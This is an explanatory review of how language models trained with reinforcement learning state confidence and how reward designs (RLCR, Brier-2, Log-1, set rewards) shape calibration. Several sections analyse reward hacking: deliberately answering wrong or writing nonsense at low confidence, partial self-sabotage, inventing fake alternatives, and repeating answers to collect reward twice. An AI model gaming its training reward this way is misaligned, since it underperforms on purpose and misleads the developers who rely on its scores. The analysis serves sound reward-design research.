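# Confidence formats and calibration in language models trained with reinforcement learning

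## The three confidence formats and how calibration is measured

A language model can state how likely its answer is to be right by writing a probability next to it, such as "Canberra, 90%". Researchers call this verbalised confidence. It helps users decide how far to rely on an answer, and it lets software pass a doubtful medical diagnosis to a physician. The probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model is right. For example, about nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% should be correct.

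Many language models are now trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, a program gives each one a reward, and a training algorithm makes the well-rewarded responses more likely. Whether the model's stated confidence can be trusted afterwards depends on what the reward measures, and may also depend on the format in which the model states its confidence. In the single-number format, the model writes one answer and one probability. In the ranked-candidates format, or top-k, it writes a fixed number k of guesses with a probability for each. In the distribution format, it lists all the answers it considers possible, with probabilities that must sum to 1.

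A model's confidence can be measured from its token probabilities as well as from a number it writes. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, objected that this is the probability of a particular wording, so a claim with many possible phrasings may get a low probability for each one even when the claim is nearly certain. Most users also can't see token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model may be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in the confidence it writes, or the reverse.

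### One question, three formats

In *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) illustrate the formats with a question from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. The question is a fill-in-the-blank sentence about what advertisements must not do, with nine options, A to I.

| Format | Final output | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | 0.98 for I | – |
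| Ranked candidates (k = 2) | 0.95 for I, 0.35 for H | 1.30 |
| Distribution | 0.60 for I, 0.15 for E, 0.10 for H, 0.05 for B, 0.02 for each of the other five options | 1.00 |

The chosen option is I in all three cases, but the confidence in it falls from 0.98 to 0.60. One question cannot show which of these numbers is best calibrated, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

For the single-number format, Wang and colleagues tell the model to reason about both its answer and its confidence, then end with a short machine-readable record of both. For ranked candidates, they ask for k guesses with a probability for each, set k to 2, and count the guess with the highest probability as the model's answer. The HotpotQA version of the distribution prompt covers open questions that require combining several facts. It tells the model to reason step by step and says it may propose fewer than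 five answers, each a single entity, a short phrase, or a yes or no. The model must always include "None of the above", reason about its confidence in each candidate, and return a list whose confidences sum to 1.0.

The probabilities for two ranked guesses can sum to more than 1 because each is the probability that one particular guess is right, and no instruction ties it to the other. In the advertising example this is incoherent, since only one option can be right. Over many such questions, the probabilities would imply an average of 1.3 right answers per question when at most one exists, so the first-guess and second-guess probabilities could not both be calibrated. A sum above 1 can be correct when a question has several right answers. Lin and colleagues used questions such as "Name any prime number below 208?", to which a model could offer 7 and 11 and rightly be almost certain of both.

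The probabilities in a distribution must sum to 1. In its written reasoning on the advertising question, the model drafted a list that gave five weak options 0.05 each, found that the total was 1.15, and cut those five to 0.02 each. The model kept option I at 0.60 from the first draft, so this correction changed only the tail of the list. If the sum rule lowered the top number, it did so when the model first divided up the probability.

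The "none of the above" option is for open questions, where nobody can list every possible answer. A model that has come up with only one candidate can give it a probability of 0.3 and assign the remaining 0.7 to all the answers it has not named. Without this option, the model would have to give its only candidate a probability of 1, even if it had little reason to believe it.

### Where the formats come from

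The single number is the oldest of the three formats. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to follow its answers to arithmetic problems with a confidence, given either as a percentage or as one of five words. They used supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model examples to imitate. They labelled each example with GPT-3's own success rate on that kind of problem, so if it solved 19% of them, every answer of that kind was labelled 19%. They acknowledge that this method is crude, since an easy problem such as 10 × 10 gets a low label when most two-digit multiplications are hard for the model. After training on addition and subtraction, the model's confidence was clearly better than a constant figure on questions with several right answers, but only matched the constant on multiplication and division. Lin and colleagues described reinforcement learning with a suitable scoring rule as more principled,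 but chose supervised training because OpenAI's interface made it easier.

A year later, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted models that had been fine-tuned with human feedback, without further training. They tested both a single guess with a probability and a ranked list of two or four guesses. The list was based on psychology experiments that found people correct biased judgements when they consider the opposite of their first view. In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Cheng Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) then studied probability distributions that models write out over a fixed set of answers, and Wang, Ma and Liu extended this format to open questions.

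### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the answers it gives at that level are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so measuring it requires many questions, each with a stated confidence and a judgement of whether the answer is correct.

The table below is an invented example, small enough to work by hand. Three models answer the same ten questions, each with three possible answers. They choose the same answers and get six right, so they differ only in their confidence.

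| Question | Answer | Graded model | Constant model | Inflated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 2 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 3 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 4 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 6 | right | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 7 | right | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
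| 10 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. The graded model gets four of its five answers at 0.80 right, and two of its five at 0.40. The constant model states 0.60 every time and gets six of its ten answers right. But the constant model's confidence does not indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong. A user with time to recheck five answers would find three of the four errors by checking the graded model's five least confident answers. With the constant model, the user would have to pick five at random and would find two errors on average. The common measures differ in how they treat this difference.

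| Measure | Graded | Constant | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Multi-class Brier score (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts answers into groups by confidence, usually ten groups of equal width, and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in the group. The inflated model has gaps of 0.15 (0.95 stated, 0.80 right) and 0.45 (0.85 stated, 0.40 right), which average to 0.30. The other two models both have an ECE of 0, so the measure does not distinguish them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can push its ECE towards zero by stating its average accuracy every time, and Tian and colleagues give the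 example of guessing randomly between two answers at 50% confidence. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose the graded model swapped its two numbers, stating 0.40 for the first five answers and 0.80 for the rest. With ten groups, its ECE would be 0.40. With all the answers in one group, average confidence would equal average accuracy and the ECE would be 0.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For the graded model, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10, and lower confidence in 2, which gives 17/24, or 0.71. The constant model ties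 on every pair and scores 0.50, which is chance level. The inflated model also scores 0.71, although its confidences are far too high, because AUROC depends only on their order.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 0.80 costs (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 and a wrong one at the same confidence costs 0.64. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected cost is

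p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is the penalty for miscalibration. It is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. The second term remains even for a perfectly calibrated model, and it shrinks as p moves towards 0 or 1. This is why the graded model (0.20) scores better than the constant one (0.24), although neither has any calibration error. A Brier score alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a model is miscalibrated or just cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones on the questions it faces.

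These three measures use one answer and one confidence number per question, so for a ranked list or a distribution, Wang and colleagues score only the candidate with the highest probability. This makes the formats comparable but ignores the rest of the list. **The multi-class Brier score** adds up the squared differences over every candidate, with 1 as the target for the right answer and 0 for the others. Assume that each model in the table above splits its remaining probability evenly between the other two answers. On question 5, the graded model's distribution is then 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. If the second answer is right, the score is 0.64 + 0.81 + 0.01 = 1.46. If the model had put all of the remaining 0.20 on that answer, the score would have been 1.28, while the ordinary Brier score would have stayed at 0.64. The multi-class score ranges from 0 to 2, where 2 means full confidence in a wrong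 answer. On a question with only two possible answers, it is twice the ordinary score, so the two scales are not interchangeable.

### Training on correctness alone

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. It has become the dominant way to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, according to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026). The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, though some versions use −1 for a wrong answer (*F-GRPO*, 2026). In both cases, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

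Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses these rewards to update the model. For each question, it samples a group of responses and compares each reward with the group's average. If three of eight responses are right, the average reward is 0.375. Each right response has a reward 0.625 above the average and becomes more likely, while each wrong response has a reward 0.375 below it and becomes less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The standard version also divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Wang and colleagues sample eight responses per question and omit this division.

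If two of the wrong responses give the same answer, one with a stated confidence of 0.95 and the other with 0.20, both earn 0 and GRPO treats them alike. The reward does not depend on the stated confidence, so the model gains nothing by expressing doubt. Declining to answer is worse than guessing, because "I don't know" earns 0 while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this reward encourages overconfident guessing.

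The argument that a correctness reward causes overconfidence is stronger for the model's choice of answers than for the confidence number it writes. The reward pushes the answers towards certainty. If one option is right 60% of the time and another 40%, a model that picks the first with probability p receives an average reward of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Training therefore favours always choosing an answer that is right only 60% of the time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which concerns models that choose among fixed options, predicts overconfidence from this reward because it is not a proper scoring rule. Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, also observe that maximising reward can concentrate a model's probability on a single output. The reward puts no direct pressure on the written number in either direction, so it fails to correct overconfidence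 there but does not directly cause it. Some of that overconfidence exists before reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, cite findings of overconfidence in pretrained models as well as in models trained with reinforcement learning. As a remedy, Damani and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts the written number's squared error from the reward for correctness.

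## Theory: rewards for one answer with one confidence number

For an answer with stated confidence q, the RLCR reward is

1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²,

where 1[correct] equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². At full confidence these come to 1 and −1, and at zero confidence both come to 0.

Damani and colleagues proved that a model never benefits under the RLCR reward from writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. This would bring its confidence error to zero on any question, since nonsense is certain to be wrong, but it would also give up any chance of the reward for a correct answer.

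### The RLCR theorem

The theorem has two parts. First, for any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability that the answer is right. Second, if the model states true probabilities, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

Both parts follow from one line of algebra. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected correctness reward is p. The expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the formula for the Brier score above. Subtracting the second from the first gives

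p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The stated confidence q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise. This proves the first part. The second part follows because the expected reward when q = p is p², which rises with p. For example, if a model has one candidate answer with a 60% chance of being right and another with a 40% chance, giving them with those confidences earns 0.36 and 0.16 on average. Nonsense at zero confidence earns 0, so any answer with some chance of being right does better if the model states that chance accurately.

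The "true probability" here is relative to the information available to the model. A written answer is either right or wrong, but as Damani and colleagues note, a model with limited information or computation can still be uncertain about which.

The theorem shows which answer is best, but not how strong the incentive to improve is. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 15% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under RLVR's plain correctness reward, but only 0.02 under RLCR. Raising it from 85% to 95% adds 0.10 under RLVR and 0.18 under RLCR. RLCR therefore gives a weaker incentive than RLVR to improve on very hard questions, even though it never favours a worse answer.

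### When a deliberate wrong answer pays more

Other ways of combining correctness and confidence in a reward do favour worse answers. Under these rewards, a model can score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with low confidence than by trying to answer correctly. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The term also covers replies such as "Unknown" if the checker marks them wrong.

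The simplest reward has no correctness term and is just −(q − 1[correct])². A calibrated answer then earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and falls to −0.25 when p is 0.5. A nonsense answer given with zero confidence earns 0, the maximum, so it beats an honest attempt on every question where the model is less than certain. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with this reward, its accuracy fell to zero.

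*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the correctness term and uses the logarithmic score, which gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This is also a proper scoring rule, because the slope of the expected reward is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. During training, the model first generates an answer, which then becomes a fixed part of the input, and the reward applies only to the confidence that follows. The model therefore cannot increase its reward by changing its answer to nonsense, but this also means the reward cannot improve its answers.

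If training is to improve the answer and the confidence together, the correctness term has to be large enough relative to the confidence penalty. Tan and colleagues write Brier-k for a reward in which the squared error is multiplied by k, so RLCR is Brier-1. A calibrated answer earns on average

p − kp(1 − p) = p(1 − k + kp).

The expected reward for an honest attempt is never negative when k is 1 or less. When k is above 1, it is negative for every p below 1 − 1/k, so a deliberate wrong answer, which earns 0, scores better. This threshold is 0.5 for Brier-2 (k = 2) and 0.75 for k = 4. Under Brier-2, if the model has a 30% chance of getting a question right, an honest attempt earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average.

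Log-1 adds a bonus of 1 for a right answer to the logarithmic score. A calibrated answer earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The two logarithmic terms sum to minus the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero at certainty and peaks at 0.693 when p is 0.5. An honest attempt therefore breaks even when p equals the entropy. Solving this numerically gives p ≈ 0.648. A model with a 60% chance of being right loses on average by trying, since 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073.

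| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Average when q = p | A deliberate error pays more when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | p | never |
| Squared error only | −(1 − q)² | −q² | −p(1 − p) | p is below 1 |
| RLCR (Brier-1) | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | p² | never |
| Brier-2 | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | 2p² − p | p is below 0.5 |
| Log-1 | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | p minus entropy | p is below about 0.648 |

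A model could also sabotage itself partially. Tan and colleagues describe a strategy of answering honestly some of the time and writing gibberish otherwise, which lets the model lower its chance of success to any chosen level and state that level as its confidence. But the averages in the fourth column are all straight lines or curves that bend upwards, so between 0 and p they are always highest at one end, and the best strategy is either to try every time or never to try.

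However, training changes accuracy in small steps, so the rewards at intermediate accuracies also matter. The Brier-2 average is 0 at p = 0, falls to −0.125 at p = 0.25, and returns to 0 at p = 0.5. Below 0.25, every small drop in accuracy raises the reward, so a model can gradually learn to give up. Between 0.25 and 0.5, a small drop lowers the reward, and the model has to produce a wrong answer with almost no confidence by chance before training can reinforce it. For Log-1, the low point is at about 0.27. This may partly explain why Damani and colleagues saw no hacking when they trained on HotpotQA with correctness plus a logarithmic score.

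Under Log-1, the reward for a right answer at confidence q is 1 + ln q, which falls without limit as q approaches 0. No finite bonus for correctness can therefore keep the reward for a right answer above the reward for a wrong one at every confidence. Clipping treats any confidence below a small number ε as ε, and any above 1 − ε as 1 − ε. At the lowest confidence, the logarithmic term is then only ln((1 − ε)/ε) higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, so a bonus larger than this gives the right answer the higher reward.

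Clipping alone does not repair the reward. Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip confidence at ε = 0.001 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. At that confidence, a wrong answer scores ln 999, or about 6.9, more than a correct one. Adding a bonus of only 1 for correct answers would leave the threshold for deliberate errors at about 0.648. The bonus would have to be at least 6.9, or the logarithmic term would have to shrink by the same factor. Tan and colleagues shrank the logarithmic term, giving it a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. With that weight, a correct answer scores more than a wrong one at any confidence above 1/203, and the lowest confidence their models could express was 1/202.

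### The general condition

Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards are safe in general. They consider any reward that pays f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, where both are smooth functions of the stated confidence. The reward encourages honest confidence and never favours a deliberate error if and only if three things hold:

1. The slopes of f and g match, in the sense that f′(q) = (1 − q)v(q) and g′(q) = −q·v(q) for the same function v.
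2. v is never negative.
3. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one.

If v is also positive everywhere, the true probability is the only best confidence to state. (The paper's own notation uses h, which is −v.)

The first two requirements come from the expected reward, pf(q) + (1 − p)g(q). Its slope as q changes is pf′(q) + (1 − p)g′(q). For honesty to be best at every p, this slope must be zero at q = p, so f′(p)/(1 − p) must equal −g′(p)/p. Call that common value v(p). Putting it back into the slope gives

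(p − q)v(q).

If v is positive, the expected reward rises as q increases to p and falls beyond it. Wherever v were negative, moving the model's confidence away from p would increase the expected reward.

The third requirement prevents deliberate errors. If a calibrated model's chance of success p rises slightly, it receives f instead of g slightly more often. Its stated confidence q rises too, but this has no first-order effect on the expected reward, because q already maximizes it. The calibrated reward therefore changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), and it never falls as p rises so long as a right answer earns at least as much reward as a wrong one at the same confidence. Because f rises with confidence and g falls, the difference is smallest at zero confidence, so it is enough to check that f(0) ≥ g(0).

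RLCR only just passes this check, since right and wrong answers both get a reward of 0 at zero confidence. Any heavier penalty fails it. Under Brier-2, for example, a right answer at zero confidence gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0. The plain correctness reward passes easily, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but its v is zero everywhere because the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

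Damani and colleagues had already stated a condition for rewards made of a fixed correctness bonus λ minus a proper scoring rule. At every confidence, the rule's penalty for a right answer may exceed its penalty for a wrong one by at most λ. This allows bounded rules other than the squared error. Tan and colleagues call their result more general because the bonus may vary with confidence. The algebraic difference is small, since any varying part of the bonus can be moved into the scoring rule, and the older condition then also reduces to f ≥ g. Tan and colleagues add a recipe in which a designer chooses almost any non-negative v, works out f and g from it, and checks a single point.

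The result also holds when confidences are rounded. Models usually write confidences in fixed steps, and Tan and colleagues show that the best available number is then always the nearest one above or below p. On a scale from 0 to 10, the best number for a model with an 87% chance of being right is either 8 or 9.

Some developers may want a model to decline when it is unsure, for example where a wrong guess would spread falsehoods. Tan and colleagues suggest starting from a safe reward, choosing a threshold t, and subtracting f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. They describe t as the point below which abstaining is better, but it is only the point where the calibrated reward is lowest. With RLCR and t = 0.25, the calibrated reward becomes (p − 0.25)², which is 0.0625 both at p = 0 and at p = 0.5. Abstaining therefore gives a higher reward than answering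 until p reaches 0.5, and a developer who wanted the cut-off at 0.25 would have to set t to 0.125.

### Averaging over abstention thresholds

The same family of rewards can be derived from a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed to discourage guessing. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold known to the model. An answer with chance p of being right earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p is above t. At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the model has more than a 75% chance of being right.

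Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried the quiz directly, putting the rules and a randomly chosen t into each training prompt, but the model's refusal rate barely changed with t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) returns to this approach on the grounds that a confidence number usually needs an outside rule to turn it into a decision.

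Wu and colleagues instead built the abstention rule into the scoring. The model writes an answer and a confidence q without seeing the threshold t, and the response counts as an abstention whenever q is below t. The reward is the average score over all thresholds. To keep the penalties bounded, they rescaled the scores so that a right answer gets 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention 2t − 1. Answering still has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above t.

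Suppose every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A right answer at confidence q earns 1 for each threshold below q and 2t − 1 for each threshold above it. The thresholds below q contribute q to the average, and those above contribute the integral of 2t − 1 from q to 1, which is q − q². The total is

q + (q − q²) = 1 − (1 − q)².

For a wrong answer, the thresholds below q contribute −q instead, so the total is −q + (q − q²) = −q². The totals for correct and wrong answers equal the RLCR rewards for those two cases.

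This gives a second way to see why RLCR works. At any threshold, a model that states its true chance of success gets whichever option is better, answering or abstaining. A higher chance of success can only improve that result. Both facts hold at every threshold, so they also hold for the average over thresholds.

Tan and colleagues proved that the link is general. Take the original quiz and give each threshold t a weight w(t) that is never negative. Adding up the scores for all thresholds below q gives

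f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt and g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt.

As long as these integrals are finite, this pair meets the general condition, with v(q) = w(q)/(1 − q). Conversely, any reward that meets the condition is a weighted average of this kind plus a constant for right answers and another for wrong ones, where the constant for right answers is at least as large. The weights are the slope of f. If they are zero over some range, the model gets the same reward for any confidence it states in that range.

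Choosing a reward therefore also means choosing how much each threshold matters, although the weights depend on how the quiz is scaled. RLCR weights all thresholds equally in the rescaled quiz, which is equivalent to a weight of 2(1 − t) in the original quiz. Equal weights in the original quiz give a different reward, with f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q). Tan and colleagues call this reward the Brier-log hybrid because it behaves like half the RLCR reward at low confidence and like the logarithmic score at high confidence.

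The logarithmic score's failure makes sense in this view, because the score would need weights proportional to 1/t, and those add up to infinity near t = 0. Wu and colleagues derived a logarithmic reward by concentrating the thresholds near 0 and 1 and cutting them off at ε and 1 − ε. Apart from a constant, averaging over these thresholds gives a correctness reward of 1 plus a logarithmic score with both changes that the repair requires, clipping and scaling by 1/ln((1 − ε)/ε).

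### Unequal penalties for overconfidence and underconfidence

If v is positive everywhere, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p, but the loss from missing p depends on the shape of v. The expected reward has slope (p − q)v(q), so each small step away from p lowers it in proportion to the distance from p and the value of v at that point. RLCR has v = 2 throughout, so the total loss is (q − p)², the same in both directions. If v rises with confidence, it is larger above p than below it, so overconfidence lowers the expected reward more than an equal amount of underconfidence. Tan and colleagues say that such a reward has an underconfidence bias, and that a reward whose v falls with confidence has an overconfidence bias.

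Two families of rewards vary this. In Underconfidence-k, v is proportional to 1/(1 + k(1 − q)), which rises with confidence. In Overconfidence-k, it is proportional to 1/(1 + kq), which falls with confidence. With k = 4, v changes fivefold between zero and full confidence. Both families approach RLCR as k shrinks to zero. As k grows, Underconfidence-k approaches the Brier-log hybrid and Overconfidence-k approaches the plain correctness reward. The table gives the penalty for stating a confidence 0.2 too high or too low when the true chance of being correct is 0.7.

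| Reward | Cost of stating 0.9 | Cost of stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The logarithmic score does not fit on this scale because its v, 1/(q(1 − q)), is lowest at q = 0.5 and rises towards both ends. It therefore penalises an error towards the nearer extreme more than an equal error towards the middle. For example, if the true chance is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected score more than stating 0.5, and if the true chance is 0.3, stating 0.1 lowers it more than stating 0.5.

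A model that could always state p exactly would be calibrated under every reward in the table except the first. A model unsure of its own p does best under any strictly proper reward by stating the average of the possible values, because the expected reward for a given q is linear in p. If p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, the model should state 0.7, however lopsided the penalties are. The mathematics therefore doesn't support Tan and colleagues' suggestion that such a model has an incentive to lean towards the side with the smaller penalty.

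The asymmetry matters when the confidence a model writes differs from its target. During training, models sample their responses at random, so the written confidence varies from one response to the next. Suppose the true chance that the answer is correct is 0.7, and the written confidence is always 0.2 above or 0.2 below the target, equally often. Under RLCR, the best target is still 0.7. Under the Brier-log hybrid, it is 0.6, because errors on the high side lose more reward, and the model ends up underconfident by 10 percentage points on average.

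Unequal penalties can also change how fast a model's calibration improves. A reward whose v rises with confidence corrects overconfidence more strongly than underconfidence of the same size, which could help with models that start training overconfident. In the training runs of Tan and colleagues, average confidence relative to accuracy mostly followed the order in the table, and the plain correctness reward produced the most overconfident models.

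## Theory: rewards for several answers and whole distributions

The RLCR reward is also a special case of the multi-class Brier score. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) derived this link in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, while training models to forecast news events. One of their questions was who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. Nobody can list every possible answer in advance, so the model writes its best guess with a probability q, and the score treats every other answer as having probability 0.

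If the guess is right, only its own entry contributes to the multi-class Brier score, which is (1 − q)². If the guess is wrong, it contributes q², and the right answer contributes another 1 because it had probability 0 and should have had 1. Chandak and colleagues reverse the sign and add 1, so a right guess earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², exactly as under RLCR. The bonus for correctness that Damani and colleagues added to a calibration penalty is therefore equivalent to the Brier penalty for giving the right answer no probability. Chandak and colleagues report this quantity as the "Brier score", although it runs from −1 to 1 and higher values are better.

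The same steps work for a whole distribution. If the model gives probability q_k to each answer k, and y is the right answer, then 1 minus the multi-class Brier score is

2q_y − Σ q_k².

This is the full Brier reward.

Chandak and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is technically incorrect to treat all other answers as having probability 0, since a model that gives its guess 0.6 must give other answers some probability. Ideally, they write, the model would report all of these guesses, but they leave this to future work. An older result on scoring ranked lists, from *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), suggests that the shortcut does little harm. The paper's method takes a list of the likeliest classes, spreads the leftover probability over the unlisted ones, and scores the resulting distribution. If a model gives one answer 0.6 and there are 1,000 other possible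 answers, each of them gets 0.0004, which changes the score by less than 0.001 compared with giving them 0. The more possible answers there are, the closer the score comes to RLCR's.

In training, Chandak and colleagues added an extra point to this score for a correct answer, because they found that the Brier score alone hurt exploration on hard questions. A calibrated answer with chance p of being right then earns p + p² on average instead of p². Raising p from 5% to 15% adds 0.12 to the expected reward instead of 0.02.

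### Rewarding only the most confident answer

Suppose a question has one right answer and, given what the model knows, that answer is A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3, C with probability 0.1, and something else with probability 0.1.

Wang and colleagues apply the RLCR reward to the most confident answer in all three formats. In the distribution format, a response whose probabilities do not sum to 1 earns −1. No valid response earns less than this, and a wrong answer at full confidence earns the same.

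The honest distribution earns 0.5² = 0.25 on average. A distribution with 0.5 on A, 0.4 on C and 0.1 on "None of the above" earns the same, as does one with 0.5 on A and the rest spread over nonsense answers. The sum rule fixes the total probability of the other answers but not how the model divides it among them. If two responses have the same top answer and the same confidence in it, GRPO doesn't favor the one with better alternatives.

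The second guess in the ranked-candidates format earns no reward, whether it is right or wrong. As long as A has the higher confidence, the model could give B a confidence of 0.01, 0.3 or 0.45, or replace B with gibberish, without changing the reward.

All three formats therefore receive the same reward for the same top answer and confidence. If one of them produces better calibration after training, the cause must be the reasoning that the prompt brings out or the need to make the probabilities sum to 1, not a reward for good alternatives. The whole distribution may still improve, since it includes the top answer's confidence.

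### "None of the above" as the most confident answer

On open questions, a model should sometimes give "None of the above" the highest probability, such as when the only plausible answer it can name has a 30% chance of being right.

Wang and colleagues describe no exception for this case. Their checker uses another model to judge whether the final answer matches the reference answer, and "None of the above" would presumably fail that test every time. If so, the honest distribution earns −0.7² = −0.49. The model would do better to overstate its confidence in the named answer. Giving that answer slightly more than 0.5 makes it the top entry and earns about 0.05. The model would do better still to invent alternatives. Putting 0.3 on the named answer, 0.28 on "None of the above" and 0.21 on each of two made-up answers earns 0.09, as much as an honest response in the single-number format, because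 the reward doesn't depend on how the model fills the rest of the list.

Counting "None of the above" as right whenever all the named answers are wrong would be worse. A model could then name only nonsense answers, put all its probability on "None of the above" and earn the maximum reward of 1 on every question. The simplest fix is to exclude that entry when choosing the top answer, so that the model's answer is the named one with the highest probability. The honest distribution then earns 0.09.

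### Rewarding a set of answers

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* uses a reward that depends on every answer the model lists. The model writes exactly K different answers with a confidence for each, and the reward is

Σ o_i − (1/K) Σ (q_i − o_i)²,

where o_i is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first sum counts the right answers and the second term is the average squared confidence error. With K = 1, this is RLCR.

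Puri and colleagues also train with the first sum alone. If the question has one right answer, that sum is 1 when any of the K answers is right, which is the measure known as pass@K. If the question has several right answers, as when a patient's symptoms fit more than one diagnosis, the model earns a point for each one it finds, so the best strategy is to list as many of them as K allows.

With honest confidences, an answer that has chance p of being right contributes p − p(1 − p)/K to the expected reward. In the example with K = 3, A contributes 0.417, B 0.230 and C 0.070, for a total of 0.717. The contribution rises with p, so the best set consists of the three most likely answers. The reward doesn't depend on their order, as long as each answer keeps its own confidence. Puri and colleagues still use the first answer in the set to measure top-1 accuracy, because they found that the model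 treats it as the most likely.

The confidences show which answer the model prefers, but the reward for getting that preference right is small. If the model swaps the confidences of A and B, the set reward falls by only 0.027, while the top-answer reward falls by 0.20.

This is partly because the squared errors are divided by K. The division doesn't encourage deliberate errors, since Tan and colleagues showed that these never increase the expected reward when the weight on the squared error is 1 or less, and 1/K never exceeds 1. But it does reduce the penalty for miscalibration. Overstating one confidence by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.04 in the single-number format and by 0.013 in a set of three.

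For questions with one right answer, Puri and colleagues withhold a separate reward for correct formatting if the confidences sum to more than 1. The sum can be below 1, so the model needs no "None of the above" entry. In the example, honest confidences sum to 0.9. A model that always made its confidences sum to 1 would add 0.033 to each and lose only about 0.001 in reward. The loss is larger on hard questions. If the three answers had chances of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, the model would have to add 0.233 to each confidence and would lose 0.054. Puri and colleagues still saw confidences sum to 1 throughout training on hard questions.

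Their rule against repeated answers is essential, because without it the model could write A three times and earn 3 × 0.417 = 1.25. Under the rule, a response that repeats an answer loses all its rewards, but repeats are detected by comparing normalised texts. With a checker that accepts "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" for "Geoffrey Hinton", such as the one Chandak and colleagues use, a model could be rewarded twice by writing both names. Combining such a checker with a set reward would require a test of whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

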